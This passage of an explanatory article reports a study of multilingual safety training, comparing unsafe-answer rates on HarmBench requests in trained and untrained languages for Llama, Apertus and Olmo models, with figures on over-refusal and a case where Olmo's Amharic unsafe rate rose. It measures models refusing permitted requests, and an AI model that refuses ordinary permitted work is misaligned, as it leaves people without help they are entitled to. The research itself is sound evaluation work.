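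Mathematics scores fell most for Llama, by 15.5 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the quality of the ordinary instructions in the mixture, and learning to refuse is probably not the cause. Their results for models trained on the safety data alone support this. In those runs, which started from pretrained models without any post-training, Llama's score hardly changed (56.0% to 56.3%) and a Qwen3.5 model's score rose from 85.1% to 89.5%.

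### Languages that were never in the safety data

Neuwinger and colleagues had HarmBench requests in 16 languages that the safety data left out, so they could compare those languages with the 43 non-English languages it included.

| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Other languages, before | Other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
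| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |

Llama's unsafe-answer rate fell as much in languages with no safety training examples as in languages with thousands. Greater caution in every language could explain some of this improvement but not all of it, because Llama's over-refusal rate, averaged over all 59 languages, rose by only 0.8 points. Even if the whole increase had occurred in the 16 languages with no examples, over-refusal there would be about 7.5%, and d′ would still have risen from roughly 2.7 to 3.5.

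Many of the 16 languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian is nearly the same language as Croatian and Serbian, and spoken Urdu is very close to Hindi. But Llama's rate also fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian, and neither has a relative among the trained languages. Zulu improved less, even though it is related to Swahili, which is a trained language. Its rate fell from 26.9% to 6.4% in Llama and only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Apertus.

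Face training gives no reason to expect such large improvements in untrained languages. People who practise telling Black faces apart get better with new Black faces, but we wouldn't expect them to improve almost as much with the faces of every other group. Unlike faces, requests can have the same meaning in different languages, and these results suggest that this shared meaning helps models apply their training across languages.

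This weakens the idea that every language needs its own safety exposure, but text exposure still seems to limit what later training can do. The remaining failures are concentrated in languages such as Zulu and Hausa, where Apertus still gave unsafe answers to 6.9% of requests after training. Amharic is the oddest case, because Olmo's unsafe-answer rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1% even though the safety data included the language. Olmo's answers may have been harmless before training only because its Amharic was weak. If so, the training, with its thousands of helpful replies in many languages, may have improved Olmo's Amharic more than its ability to recognize what to refuse.
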